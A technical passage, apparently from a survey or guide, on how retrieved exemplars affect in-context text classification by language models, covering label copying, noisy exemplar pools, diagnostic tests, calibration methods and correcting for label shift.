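| Predicted for each text | 0.907 (175) | 0.630 (359) | 0.930 (154) |

The trained predictor had the highest F1 on all three datasets, but it beat the best fixed number of exemplars by only 0.005 to 0.007. Parry and colleagues also present it as more efficient, but it used fewer tokens than the best fixed number only on SST-2. They also tried an untrained rule that sets the number from the spread of the retriever's similarity scores, but on every dataset it did worse than always using three exemplars.

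Ou and colleagues apply the same idea to hundreds of exemplars. Their system, AdapShot, ranks the pool by relevance and adds exemplars in batches. After each batch, it asks the model whether it is confident enough to answer and measures the entropy of the reply:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of "Yes", and 1 − p is the probability of "No". The system stops adding exemplars once H falls to a set threshold. With natural logarithms, H is 0.67 when p is 0.6 and 0.20 when p is 0.95. It is also 0.20 when p is 0.05, so by this formula a firm "No" stops the additions just as a firm "Yes" does.

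To save time, AdapShot processes every exemplar separately in advance and stores the results. It then adjusts the stored results for each exemplar's position in the new prompt, so retrieved exemplars can be reused in any order. On QNLI, AdapShot was 3.4 times as fast as a fixed prompt with 64 exemplars. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 82.5% with AdapShot, compared with 78.0% with the best fixed number of exemplars. Since AdapShot also chooses exemplars by relevance, the accuracy gain may not come from varying the number alone. Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.2% on the same task with AdapShot, which is close to guessing and below the 57.9% it scored with a fixed 512 exemplars.

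Storing exemplars separately may reduce accuracy because they can no longer attend to one another. When Bertsch and colleagues restricted attention to blocks of fewer than ten exemplars, accuracy on BANKING77 fell almost to zero. Ou and colleagues tested the method on only two tasks with fixed class labels, QNLI and CoLA, and each has just two labels, so it still needs testing on tasks with many labels.

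## When retrieved exemplars mislead the model

Retrieval works because similar texts usually have the same label. When they don't, the prompt includes an example that closely resembles the query but has a label that is wrong for the query. This can happen in several ways, each of which produces a different pattern of classification errors.

### How exemplars go wrong

A single negation can reverse a label while barely changing the wording. If the pool contains "I would recommend this phone to anyone", labelled positive, a retriever will probably rank it first for the query text "I would not recommend this phone to anyone". This problem shows up as mistakes on texts with a very close neighbour, where the model should do best.

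A pool text can also have the wrong label. Suppose an annotator files "My new card still hasn't come" under lost_or_stolen_card. The retriever may then select that exemplar for every complaint about a late card, so one labeling mistake can cause many errors. A user who lists the exemplars retrieved for each wrong prediction will see the same pool text repeatedly.

Sometimes all the retrieved exemplars have the same label, and it is wrong for the query. For example, a customer tells her bank that a shop charged her twice through Apple Pay. The bank's pool has dozens of messages about Apple Pay, nearly all about setting it up, so all eight exemplars are labelled apple_pay_or_google_pay instead of the correct transaction_charged_twice. The model and the nearest-neighbour vote then both give the wrong answer, often with high confidence.

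In other prompts, the exemplars have different labels, but none has the correct label for the text being classified. This mostly affects rare labels, such as DEMONSTRATION in the CCC protest reports, which then have low recall.

Retrieved examples can also mislead the model when they match the input's topic but the task is to classify stance or tone. "We should close the coal plants" resembles "Closing the coal plants would ruin this valley", though the writers disagree. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) tested encoders that take an instruction about which side of an argument to find. Before further training, deleting the verbs that named the side hardly changed the similarity scores. When a retriever does not distinguish stance, the labels of the examples it returns are close to a random mix, and a vote over them does little better than guessing.

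*Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GoEmotions. Annotators had labelled the comment "Ok! I like making friends" as "love", and the retriever returned four other comments about friends. The model's two leading candidates were "love" and "joy", but only one of the four comments had either label, and the model answered "joy".

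### Copying the label of a near neighbour

*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) describes a "copying effect", in which a model tends to give the query text the label of an exemplar that closely resembles it, whether or not that label is right. In one case, a reviewer writes that a music player is "not worth the price", and an exemplar describes a player as "not worth any price". The model answered "great" when that exemplar was labeled "great" and "terrible" when it was labeled "terrible", with the other two exemplars unchanged.

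One experiment measured the effect by placing an exact copy of the query text among the exemplars. When the copy had the correct label, GPT-J gave that label 90.8% of the time and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX 94.2% of the time. When the copy had the wrong label, the models gave that wrong label 73.9% and 81.7% of the time, respectively. GPT-J classified 73.2% of the reviews correctly without exemplars, so if the copy had no influence, it would have given the wrong label only about 27% of the time.

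A model is more likely to copy an exemplar's label when the exemplar is similar to the input. Lyu and colleagues found that random labels did almost as well as correct ones when exemplars were drawn at random, as Min and colleagues had reported, but did much worse when the exemplars were the texts nearest to the input. The earlier finding that labels hardly matter therefore doesn't hold for retrieved exemplars.

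A likely mechanism is that some of the transformer's attention heads find an earlier passage similar to the current one and make the model more likely to repeat what followed it. In a classification prompt, a label follows each example's text, so a closer match between an example and the input probably makes the model more likely to repeat that example's label.

Copying labels from exemplars can spread an annotator's mistake, but it also passes on correct labels, which is part of the reason retrieval works. Gao and colleagues reason that if a model leans towards the labels of similar exemplars, the best exemplars are those that share the query text's correct label.

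A model that writes out its reasoning can copy intermediate results from an example as well as its label. In one case from *From Harm to Help* (2025), a worked example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each summed to about 18. The next problem used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22. The model reused the two sums of 18, although the new problem required something else.

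### Wrong labels in the pool

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied false labels on 14 text classification datasets. They gave models up to 40 randomly drawn exemplars in which every text of one class had the same wrong label. With 40 exemplars, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than with correct labels. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half the labels were wrong. On most datasets, the gap grew as they added exemplars.

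On datasets with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the particular wrong label it had learned from the exemplars, rather than simply making random errors. After 40 exemplars, it did so twice as often as at the start.

Halawi and colleagues also read predictions from the model's intermediate layers. Accuracy was similar with correct and false labels until about the middle of the network, then diverged. With false labels, GPT-J averaged 37.4% accuracy in full and 47.7% without the layers after the sixteenth, so its middle layers apparently held better answers than its output showed. Switching off five attention heads that copied labels closed 38.9% of the gap between false and correct labels. For GPT-NeoX, removing the later layers gained less than a point.

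Real pools seldom have every label wrong. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) changed 30% of the pool's labels to plausible wrong ones, the kind a hurried annotator might choose, and tested models that return a probability for each option. One model, Jev, lost 7.0 points of accuracy. Six others lost 12.6 on average, and four of those did worse than with no exemplars. Jev lost only 3.9 points when the wrong labels were chosen without regard to plausibility. With 10% plausible errors, its accuracy was still 8.1 points higher with exemplars than without.

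Whether the wrong labels were the same made a larger difference. When the mislabeled examples retrieved for a text all had the same wrong label, Jev's accuracy was more than 13 points lower than when the same number of mislabeled examples had different wrong labels. For the six other models, the difference was 2.8 to 10.1 points.

Wrong labels among the retrieved examples are more likely to match or outnumber the correct label when they are all the same. Suppose all eight neighbours of a text belong to its class, and each has an independent 30% chance of being mislabelled. If all errors give the same wrong label, that label ties with or outnumbers the correct one in 19% of prompts. If each error is equally likely to give any of ten wrong labels, one of them does so in about 1.4% of prompts.

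*Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) suggests that, in the classification setting it studied, a transformer averages over many exemplars, so correct labels reinforce one another and scattered errors mostly cancel out. But annotators' mistakes are often not scattered. Someone who misunderstands the difference between a protest and a rally will make the same mistake every time.

### Eight exemplars with the same label

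*In-Context Fixation* examines the extreme case, in which all the exemplars share a label that is wrong for the query text. The main task was to decide whether a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", fits a dog or a cat. When all eight exemplars were labelled "cat", six base models (models not trained to follow instructions) with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters recognised dogs at most 12% of the time, and four of them never did. With four exemplars for each label, accuracy ranged from 51% to 86%.

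Qwen3-8B, the largest of the six models, still recognised 42% of the dogs when seven exemplars were labelled "cat" and one was labelled "dog", but it recognised none when all eight were labelled "cat". One correct label among the exemplars may therefore affect the result much more than its share of the prompt suggests.

In a version with four animals, the exemplars were labelled "cat", "bird" and "fish", and the query described a dog, so only the correct label was missing. Pythia-1B was right 1% of the time, Llama-3.2-1B 44% and Qwen3-8B 46%, compared with 78% to 92% when all four labels appeared. A varied prompt without the correct label still lowers accuracy, but less than a uniform one does, at least for two of these models.

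These tasks are very artificial. The descriptions are a few words long, each class has ten test items, and the labels are everyday words. In the main task, three of the six models were near chance even with balanced exemplars, so their fall to zero shows a strong bias towards the repeated label more than a loss of ability.

The gap between balanced and uniform labels also depends on how the prompt is formatted. Without chat formatting, the two instruction-tuned models in the study had gaps of 52 to 87 points. Writing the prompt as a chat reduced the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B, but Qwen2.5-7B behaved unpredictably in chat format and, by one measure, did better with the uniform labels. The study tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether frontier models show the same collapse.

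Results on real texts show a similar but weaker effect. In Mishra and colleagues' development data, unanimous neighbours were wrong for about 2% of BFRS reports, 6% of Manifesto sentences and 21% of CCC reports. When the neighbours were unanimous, neither Mistral-7B nor Llama-3.3-70B was more accurate than the neighbours' vote. A model that is good at the task will sometimes choose a different label from unanimous neighbours, as GPT-4o-mini did with some film reviews.

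### Do larger models resist better?

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tests whether models follow worked examples of a false rule. In one item, the user states a made-up law of physics, that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, and gives three examples. The prompt then asks for the actual average force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The made-up law gives 24 newtons, but the right answer is 8. The benchmark has 3,500 such items from seven subjects. Its main score, the reality rate, is the share of right answers among those that are either right or follow the false rule.

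The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 72.3% on an ordinary test of in-context learning, compared with 44.9% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but its reality rate was lower, at 24.1% compared with 27.6%. The larger model was better at learning from examples and slightly more likely to follow misleading ones. Almost all of the decline in reality rate came between 8 and 14 billion parameters, since the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models scored 27.7% and 27.5%. The results are stronger evidence that size did not protect the models from misleading examples than that it makes them more vulnerable.

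Removing the examples raised the reality rate by 29.8 points on average, compared with 7.5 points for removing only the user's statement of the law. Among six frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest reality rate, 55.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash the lowest, 13.6%.

None of these items is a text classification task, and they put far more pressure on the model than a typical set of retrieved exemplars, because all the examples support one false rule and the user vouches for it. The low scores show that consistent examples can mislead even very capable models, but we can't predict from them how often a frontier model will copy the wrong label from one mislabelled text.

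### Finding the failures

The label-swap test measures how strongly a model follows exemplar labels on a project's own data. The user picks two common labels and runs the classifier normally, then swaps those labels in the exemplars and runs it again with everything else unchanged. The score is the percentage of predictions of either label that change to the other. A model that ignored the exemplars' labels would score 0%, and one that followed them completely would score 100%.

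For the pairs that Mishra and colleagues swapped, the table gives the percentage of predictions on the test sets that switched.

| Dataset and swapped labels | Mistral-7B, exemplars only | Mistral-7B, with definitions | Llama-3.3-70B, exemplars only | Llama-3.3-70B, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto (welfare, environmentalism) | 45 | 26 | 71 | 9 |
| CCC (protest, rally) | 64 | 44 | 69 | 20 |
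| BFRS (assassination, terrorism) | 70 | 65 | 89 | 79 |

When the prompt contained only exemplars, the larger model switched more often on all three datasets. When it also contained the category definitions, the larger model switched much less often on Manifesto and CCC. Larger models seem to be better at using whatever the prompt contains, so they benefit more from definitions that counter bad exemplars. BFRS is the exception, perhaps because one killing can plausibly count as both an assassination and terrorism.

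The test changes every exemplar with either label, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a single mislabelled text. To measure that effect, a user can change only the nearest exemplar's label and count the switches again.

Overall accuracy can hide these failures, so it helps to score texts whose retrieved examples all share one label separately from texts whose examples have different labels. If the shared label is wrong for the text, this suggests a problem in the pool or the retriever. It also helps to split the mixed cases by whether the correct label appears among the examples. If accuracy is low only when that label is missing, the prompt needs to cover more labels. Texts with mixed examples also tend to be harder, so a fair test compares accuracy on them with zero-shot accuracy on the same texts.

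In a comparison of predictions with and without exemplars, the most informative cases are the texts that the model classified correctly without exemplars and wrongly with them. Suppose exemplars correct 90 of 1,000 predictions and spoil 40. Accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, but that figure doesn't show the 40 new errors. For each one, a person can check whether the model gave the nearest exemplar's label, whether that exemplar was labeled correctly, and whether the correct label for the text appeared in the prompt.

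For tasks about stance, the retriever needs its own test. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) has a language model rewrite each statement in two ways. One version takes the opposite position in nearly the same words, and the other keeps the position but changes the words. A suitable retriever should place the second version closer to the original. If it usually places the first closer, it will supply exemplars with the wrong stance.

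### Cleaning the pool

The easiest check is to search the pool for identical texts with different labels. Mishra and colleagues found 7 such texts in Manifesto and 5 in BFRS, besides the 40 in CCC. After that, it makes sense to reread the pool texts that were retrieved most often for queries the model misclassified, since correcting one of them affects many query texts.

When nobody can determine an exemplar's correct label, deleting the exemplar is safer than risking a wrong label. In Bodner's tests on Jev, deleting exemplars lowered the score by 13.1 points less than mislabeling them did. A general audit improved the same model's score by only about one point. Annotators' time is therefore better spent on pairs of labels that people often confuse, because those errors tend to concentrate on one competing label.

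### Choosing exemplars around the model's doubts

Gao and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty to choose exemplars. Their method first runs the model on the query text without exemplars and records the two most probable labels. It then goes down the retriever's ranking and keeps only texts that have one of those two labels. A stricter version also requires that the model, without exemplars, misclassified the text as the other of the two labels. These texts show the model where it tends to confuse the two.

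The tests used film reviews with five labels, sexist posts with four labels, and GoEmotions, on two sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM 2. Compared with plain retrieval, the strict version raised macro F1 by 3.9 points on the smaller model and 1.4 on the larger. The share of exemplars with the correct label rose from 30.9% to 44.2% on average across the versions of the method.

The strict version has to search far down the ranking for exemplars. It needed more than 250 candidates to find four exemplars for a sexist post, while the basic version needed up to 16. The strict version also depends on the correct label being one of the model's first two guesses.

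Selecting exemplars that the model got wrong creates another problem when the pool is noisy, because mislabelled texts look like the model's mistakes. Suppose 5% of pool labels are wrong and the model without exemplars gets 80% of the correctly labelled texts right. Its mistakes on the other 20% make up 19% of the pool. If it also disagrees with nine in ten of the wrong labels, that adds another 4.5% of the pool. Mislabelled texts then make up 4.5 of every 23.5 candidates, or 19%, nearly four times their share of the pool. Cleaning should therefore come before selection.

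### Adding a missing label

*In-Context Fixation* recommends ending every prompt with one correctly labelled exemplar of a different class. In its tests, placing this exemplar just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while placing it at the start had no effect. But the exemplar had the query's correct label, which nobody knows in practice. The result may only show that the model copies the last label it sees.

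Including exemplars of every label may not be worth the prompt space. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) classified scientists' reasons for citing one another, and compared three exemplars with six that covered all the labels. The test set was too small to show a reliable difference. On Manifesto and BFRS, searching for exemplars within each label did worse than searching the whole pool.

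A more selective approach is to run the model without exemplars first, then keep the nearest exemplars and add one for each label that the model rated likely but the neighbours lack. This would have added a transaction_charged_twice exemplar to the Apple Pay prompt if the model had rated that label likely. The approach follows from the evidence on missing labels but still needs a direct test.

### Weakening the copying itself

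When labels are unreliable, a user can make them harder for the model to copy. Lyu and colleagues built exemplars from unlabelled text and gave them random labels. They then made two changes: they replaced each label with a synonym, such as "good" for "great", and used the sentence next to the closest match instead of the match. On six datasets, GPT-J averaged 61.0% without exemplars, 58.5% with the nearest sentences and random labels, and 65.8% with both changes.

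When most labels are correct, the same changes would throw away useful information. Removing only the closest matches seems to have little effect. When Mishra and colleagues excluded exemplars with a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more, F1 changed by at most 0.008.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust how sharply the model focuses its attention on particular parts of the prompt. The adjustment improved results with noisy exemplars, but they tested it only on question answering with two older models, GPT-2 and Llama2-7B. It also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services seldom give.

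### Falling back to zero-shot

Leaving the exemplars out sometimes works best. Without them, the smaller Flan-PaLM 2 averaged a macro F1 of 46.8 on Gao and colleagues' three tasks, compared with 45.6 with four retrieved exemplars and 45.4 with eight. The larger model gained about two points from retrieval. Decider Flash, one of the models in Bodner's study, lost 14.5 points when he added exemplars retrieved from a pool without planted errors.

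Exemplars can mislead a model even when their labels are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and Yang (2026) changed the texts of exemplars while keeping the labels correct for the new texts. Accuracy sometimes fell substantially, especially with smaller models and harder tasks.

Development texts make it easy to decide whether to use exemplars or fall back to zero-shot classification for a whole dataset, but deciding for each text is harder. Always choosing the zero-shot answer when the two answers differ gives the same results as zero-shot classification alone, so the rule needs another signal, such as low similarity to the nearest exemplar or high zero-shot confidence. Development texts can show whether either signal separates the predictions that exemplars correct from those they spoil. If neither does, a person can review the texts on which the answers differ.

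## Correcting for a different mix of labels

Even when every exemplar has the right label, the labels can appear in the wrong proportions. In Wu and colleagues' binary test set, half of the texts were illicit. On a real platform the share might be 5%, and a classifier that did well on the test set would then raise far more false alarms for each illicit post it found. Statisticians call it label shift when some labels become more common and others rarer, while the texts within each label stay the same. A label's prevalence is the share of texts that have it.

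### Pool, prompt and target

The pool mix is each label's share of the exemplar pool, the prompt mix is its share of the exemplars in one prompt, and the target mix is its share of the texts the user wants to classify.

When a user draws exemplars at random, the mix of labels in the prompt differs from the mix in the pool only by chance. When a retriever selects them, the mix in the prompt depends on the query text. Suppose that half of the pool is illicit, that an illicit query retrieves 90% illicit exemplars, and that a benign query retrieves 10%. If 5% of the target texts are illicit, the average prompt has 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 10% = 14% illicit exemplars, which matches neither the 50% in the pool nor the 5% in the target texts.

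Most of this variation is useful, because a prompt full of illicit exemplars is evidence that the query text is illicit too. Jiang and colleagues' selector deliberately strengthens the effect by favouring exemplars whose label probabilities match those of the query text. A correction that balanced the labels in every prompt would discard this evidence.

### The pull of common and recent labels

But models also follow the mix of labels in the prompt when it carries no information. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 classify film reviews, half of them positive, using four exemplars that stayed the same for every review. The model predicted a label far too often when it was more common in the prompt (majority-label bias) and favoured labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias). With three positive exemplars followed by a negative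 one, it classified nearly 90% of the reviews as negative.

A third bias comes from pretraining. GPT-3 generally predicted label names more often when they were frequent on the web. On a set of encyclopedia entries with 14 equally common labels, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

These biases can leave the model's ranking of the texts almost intact. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a high probability of being positive. When Zhao and colleagues raised the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68, accuracy on the validation set reached 94%. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) reports the same pattern with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Across prompts that varied the mix and order of four exemplars, the average ROC-AUC typically exceeded 0.95, while the average F1 hardly reached 0.8.

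Recency bias also explains what Wu and colleagues saw when they grouped the examples in long prompts by label. The false positive rate rose substantially when the illicit examples came last and fell when the benign ones did, though the model might then miss more illicit texts.

The direction of the bias may depend on the model. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an "anti-recency bias" in Qwen2.5 models, whose predictions shift away from the labels they have just read. A user can measure the effect by reversing the order of the examples and comparing how often the model predicts each label.

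When exemplars are drawn at random, a simple precaution is to include the same number from each label and mix their order. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) balances its prompts where possible, so that a change in label frequencies cannot explain the gains from exemplars. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) attributes majority-label bias to a lack of attention on the scarcer label's positions, and reduces the bias by amplifying what those positions contribute inside the model.

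### Retrieving from an unbalanced pool

Retrieval only partly protects against a lopsided pool. In *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built pools in which the largest class had up to 100 times as many texts as the smallest, and used balanced test sets. The table gives the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model's average accuracy, in percent, on two review datasets and two topic datasets, with 16 exemplars.

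| Largest class to smallest | Random | Nearest by embedding | Nearest, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50.68 | 59.93 | 59.53 |
| 10:1 | 46.65 | 55.57 | 58.94 |
| 50:1 | 41.30 | 50.78 | 55.58 |
| 100:1 | 39.90 | 48.65 | 52.83 |

Accuracy falls by about 11 points between the first row and the last with both random and retrieved exemplars. On AG News, most of the loss came from the two rarest classes. Using more exemplars did not solve the problem. At 100:1, going from 8 to 16 retrieved exemplars raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. A larger pool did not solve it either. On Yahoo questions, the researchers kept 50 texts in the smallest class and expanded the largest from 50 to 5,000, and accuracy fell even though the pool had only gained labelled texts.

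Neither of the obvious remedies helped much. At a ratio of 100:1, accuracy with eight exemplars averaged 45.10% over six selection methods. Duplicating texts from the rare classes raised it to 46.30%, and taking equal numbers of exemplars from each class lowered it to 42.46%. Taking equal numbers has the same drawback as in Mishra and colleagues' tests, where searching within each label retrieved less relevant texts.

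The reweighting in the last column changes the retriever's ranking. It multiplies each candidate's similarity to the query text by a number for the candidate's class:

new score = (w_j + β_j) × similarity

Here w_j is larger for classes with fewer texts in the pool. The second term, β_j, allows for the few texts in a rare class possibly not representing it well. The method finds β_j by trying different values and measuring the model's errors on a balanced set of 100 labelled texts. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, reweighting raised average accuracy at 100:1 from 65.72% to 73.20%.

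The test sets were balanced, so the unbalanced pools had the wrong mix by design, and the results do not show that every pool should be balanced. If the target texts were as unbalanced as the pool, favouring the common classes would often be right. Gao, Zhang and colleagues also tested a dataset of emotions in which 33% of the texts express joy and 4% express surprise. Reweighting raised the average macro F1 on this dataset from 32.12 to 36.69, but macro F1 gives surprise as much weight as joy.

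### Calibration

Another approach leaves the prompt alone and adjusts the model's output. Researchers call this calibration, by analogy with zeroing a scale before weighing something. (In statistics, the word usually means making a model's confidence match its accuracy.)

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed, estimates the bias by giving the model a text without content. Write D for the instructions and exemplars. The method has three steps:

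1. Put "N/A" in place of the query text and record the probability of each label.
2. Run the model on the real query text x with the same D.
3. Divide each label's probability for x by its probability for "N/A", and choose the label with the highest result.

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x, D) / p(y | "N/A", D)

The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. In one prompt with two exemplars, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. If it gave a review a 60% probability of being positive, the corrected scores would be 0.600 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.400 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the prediction would change to negative. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for three content-free inputs. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

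Contextual calibration assumes that a text without content should be equally likely to have any label, and therefore that all labels are equally common. It also assumes that "N/A" is neutral. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found that it is not neutral in QNLI, where "N/A" stands in for both the question and the sentence. The two therefore match, which pushes the model towards "yes". Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on this task from 81.20% to 56.86%.

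Batch calibration replaces the empty text with real ones. It runs the model on M unlabelled texts, averages the probability of each label, and divides by that average:

b(y) = (1/M) × Σ p(y | xᵢ, D)

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x, D) / b(y)

Zhou and colleagues do the division by subtracting logarithmic scores. The texts can be the same ones being classified, so the method needs no extra model runs, and about ten texts were enough for a strong result. With one exemplar per label, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose from 66.20% to 74.41% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.16% to 81.09% for the larger PaLM 2-L. On QNLI, PaLM 2-S scored 82.45%. The method treats a label's high average score as model bias, which is justified only if the labels are equally common in the batch.

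Both corrections were designed for a fixed prompt, but with retrieved exemplars, D and its biases change for every query text. A user could run contextual calibration separately for each prompt, but this takes three extra model runs per query text, and in Tan and colleagues' tests it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy from 74.11% to 72.82%.

Their own method, Surprise Calibration, estimates the bias from the exemplars in each prompt:

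1. Just before the model reads the label of exemplar j, record the probability p(c) that it gives to each label c.
2. Turn these into surprise values. The exemplar's actual label gets −log p(c), and every other label gets log p(c). If the model gave "negative" a probability of 0.1 and the label is "negative", that label gets 2.30 and "positive" gets log 0.9 = −0.11.
3. Feed the surprise values of all the exemplars, in order, into a small recurrent network, which produces an adjustment a(y) for each label.
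4. Add the adjustment to the model's log-probability for the query text:

log q(y | x) = log p(y | x, D) + a(y)

The small network learns from labelled query texts, while the language model's weights stay fixed. With three exemplars retrieved by BM25, average accuracy on eight datasets rose from 74.11% to 78.70% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 77.42% to 80.96% for Qwen2.5-7B. Batch calibration reached 76.51% and 78.83% for the same two models, respectively.

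The size of the surprise values may matter little. On MNLI, MRPC and QNLI, the method raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points with the smaller model. When Tan and colleagues kept only the signs of the values, accuracy on these datasets changed by less than a point. The signs indicate only which label each exemplar has, so most of the gain on these datasets seems to come from the labels and their order.

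Surprise Calibration does not assume that labels are equally common. But a network trained to predict labels also learns how common each label is in its training texts, so the adjustment probably suits target texts with a similar mix of labels.

### When balance is the wrong goal

Suppose a correction assumes that both labels are equally common, but 50 of the 1,000 posts a classifier sorts are illicit. Suppose also that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, so that, for example, 90% of the posts to which it gives a 0.9 probability of being illicit are illicit.

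| Probability of "illicit" | Illicit posts | Benign posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 56 |
| 0 | 0 | 890 |

Without correction, the classifier flags the 40 posts in the first row. It makes 18 errors (4 false alarms and 14 misses), so its accuracy is 98.2%. The average probability of "illicit" is (40 × 0.9 + 70 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.05, which equals the true prevalence. Batch calibration divides each label's probability by that label's average. A post with a probability of 0.2 now scores 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 for "illicit" and 0.8 / 0.95 = 0.84 for "benign", so the classifier flags it. This raises the number of flagged posts to 110, of which 60 are benign. Accuracy falls to 94.0%, and precision falls from 90% to 45%.

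The classifier had no bias, and the correction made it stop accounting for how rare illicit posts are. Contextual calibration would do the same if the model gave "N/A" a 5% probability of being illicit. A real model may be biased enough that these methods still help on an unbalanced set, but they overcorrect by the amount of the true imbalance.

Batch calibration lowered accuracy in some of Zhou and colleagues' tests. With PaLM 2-L, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on MRPC and 3.0 on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Uneven labels are one possible cause. Using labelled texts to choose the strength of the correction can limit the loss. A strength of 0 leaves the scores unchanged, and 1 applies the correction in full. With a strength chosen this way, PaLM 2-S rose from 68.6% to 74.3% on MRPC, but by only one point on average across the 13 tasks. The labelled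 texts need the same label mix as the target texts, or the chosen strength will suit the wrong mix.

### The prior-shift correction

If the user knows the target mix, a better correction follows from Bayes' rule. For two labels, the rule gives the odds that text x is illicit:

p(illicit | x) / p(benign | x) = [p(x | illicit) / p(x | benign)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Here π is the prevalence of illicit texts. The first bracket measures how much more typical the text is of illicit posts than of benign ones. The second gives the prior odds, the odds before anyone reads the text. Under label shift, only the prior odds change. To move from an old prevalence π to a new one π′, the user therefore multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

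new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose a classifier gives a post a 0.60 probability of being illicit when half of all posts are illicit. The old odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, and the old prior odds are 1. If only 5% of posts are illicit, the new prior odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. The new odds are 1.5 × 0.053 = 0.079, which corresponds to a probability of 0.079 / 1.079 = 0.07. A post would need an old probability above 0.95 to remain more likely illicit than benign.

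With more than two labels, the user multiplies each label's probability by its new prevalence divided by its old one, then rescales:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × π′(y) / π(y)

*TAFFY* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, uses the same kind of weighting to simulate label shift. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* derives the formula for prompted language models but, like earlier work, assumes that the new mix is uniform.

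The old prevalence is hard to determine for a prompted model. It may not match the mix of labels in the pool or the prompt, because the model's pretraining and the label names also affect its predictions. With the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the average probability of "positive" was above one half for every prompt except the one with four negative examples.

The user can solve this problem by running the whole classifier, including the retriever, on development texts with a known label mix and adjusting its probabilities until they match the observed frequencies. For example, about 60% of the texts with an adjusted probability near 0.60 should be illicit. The old prevalence is then the share of illicit texts in the development set. The mix of labels in the prompt varies, but the correction still works because a fixed retriever always gives the same text the same exemplars, so the classifier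 assigns each text a fixed probability. The user has to repeat the adjustment after any change to the pool or the prompt.

This correction moves the boundary between the labels. With two labels, it multiplies every text's odds by the same number, so it can't improve a poor ranking. If an unbalanced pool has kept the right exemplars out of the prompt, the retrieval or the pool needs to be improved first.

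### Estimating the new mix

The user often does not know how common each label is in the new texts. Counting the classifier's predictions gives a poor answer when a label is rare, because false alarms can outnumber the true cases. But the count can be corrected. If the classifier's recall is R and its false positive rate is F, the share of texts that it flags is

s = π′R + (1 − π′)F

and solving for the prevalence gives

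π′ = (s − F) / (R − F)

With 200 exemplars, Wu and colleagues' classifier had a recall of 0.947 and a false positive rate of 0.058. If it flagged 10.2% of a large set of new posts, the corrected estimate of the share of positive posts would be (0.102 − 0.058) / (0.947 − 0.058) ≈ 0.05, about half the share flagged.

With more labels, the user replaces R and F with a table of how often the classifier confuses each label with each other label, and solves one equation per label. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) describes this method, called Black Box Shift Estimation, and another based on maximum likelihood, which is probably the most common. The second method can start by guessing that the new mix equals the old one. It applies the prior-shift correction to every unlabelled text, averages the corrected probabilities, uses the average as the next guess,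 and repeats until the guess stops changing. Lecestre proves that if a small share of texts fit none of the labels, the most they can distort this estimate depends on how many there are, whatever they contain.

Neither method works if one label's texts, taken together, look like a mixture of two other labels' texts. If rally reports were indistinguishable from a mixture of protest and march reports, an increase in rallies would look the same as an increase in both protests and marches. Labels are seldom that similar, but the estimates can be very unstable when a scheme has dozens of overlapping labels.

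*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* reports that both methods were extremely unstable and could make a model perform worse than it did without correction. But it used only a few labelled texts and estimated the model's behaviour from texts the model had written. A few hundred real development texts should give a more reliable estimate.

Even then, the errors matter most when the label is rare. Wu and colleagues' test set has about 560 benign texts, so the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.08. In the example above, that uncertainty alone means the prevalence could be anywhere from 3% to 7%.

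### When the texts change as well

All of this assumes that the texts within each label stay the same. Lecestre illustrates the assumption with a test for a disease. During an epidemic, more of the people tested are ill, but their symptoms are the same as before. If a new strain causes different symptoms, the assumption fails.

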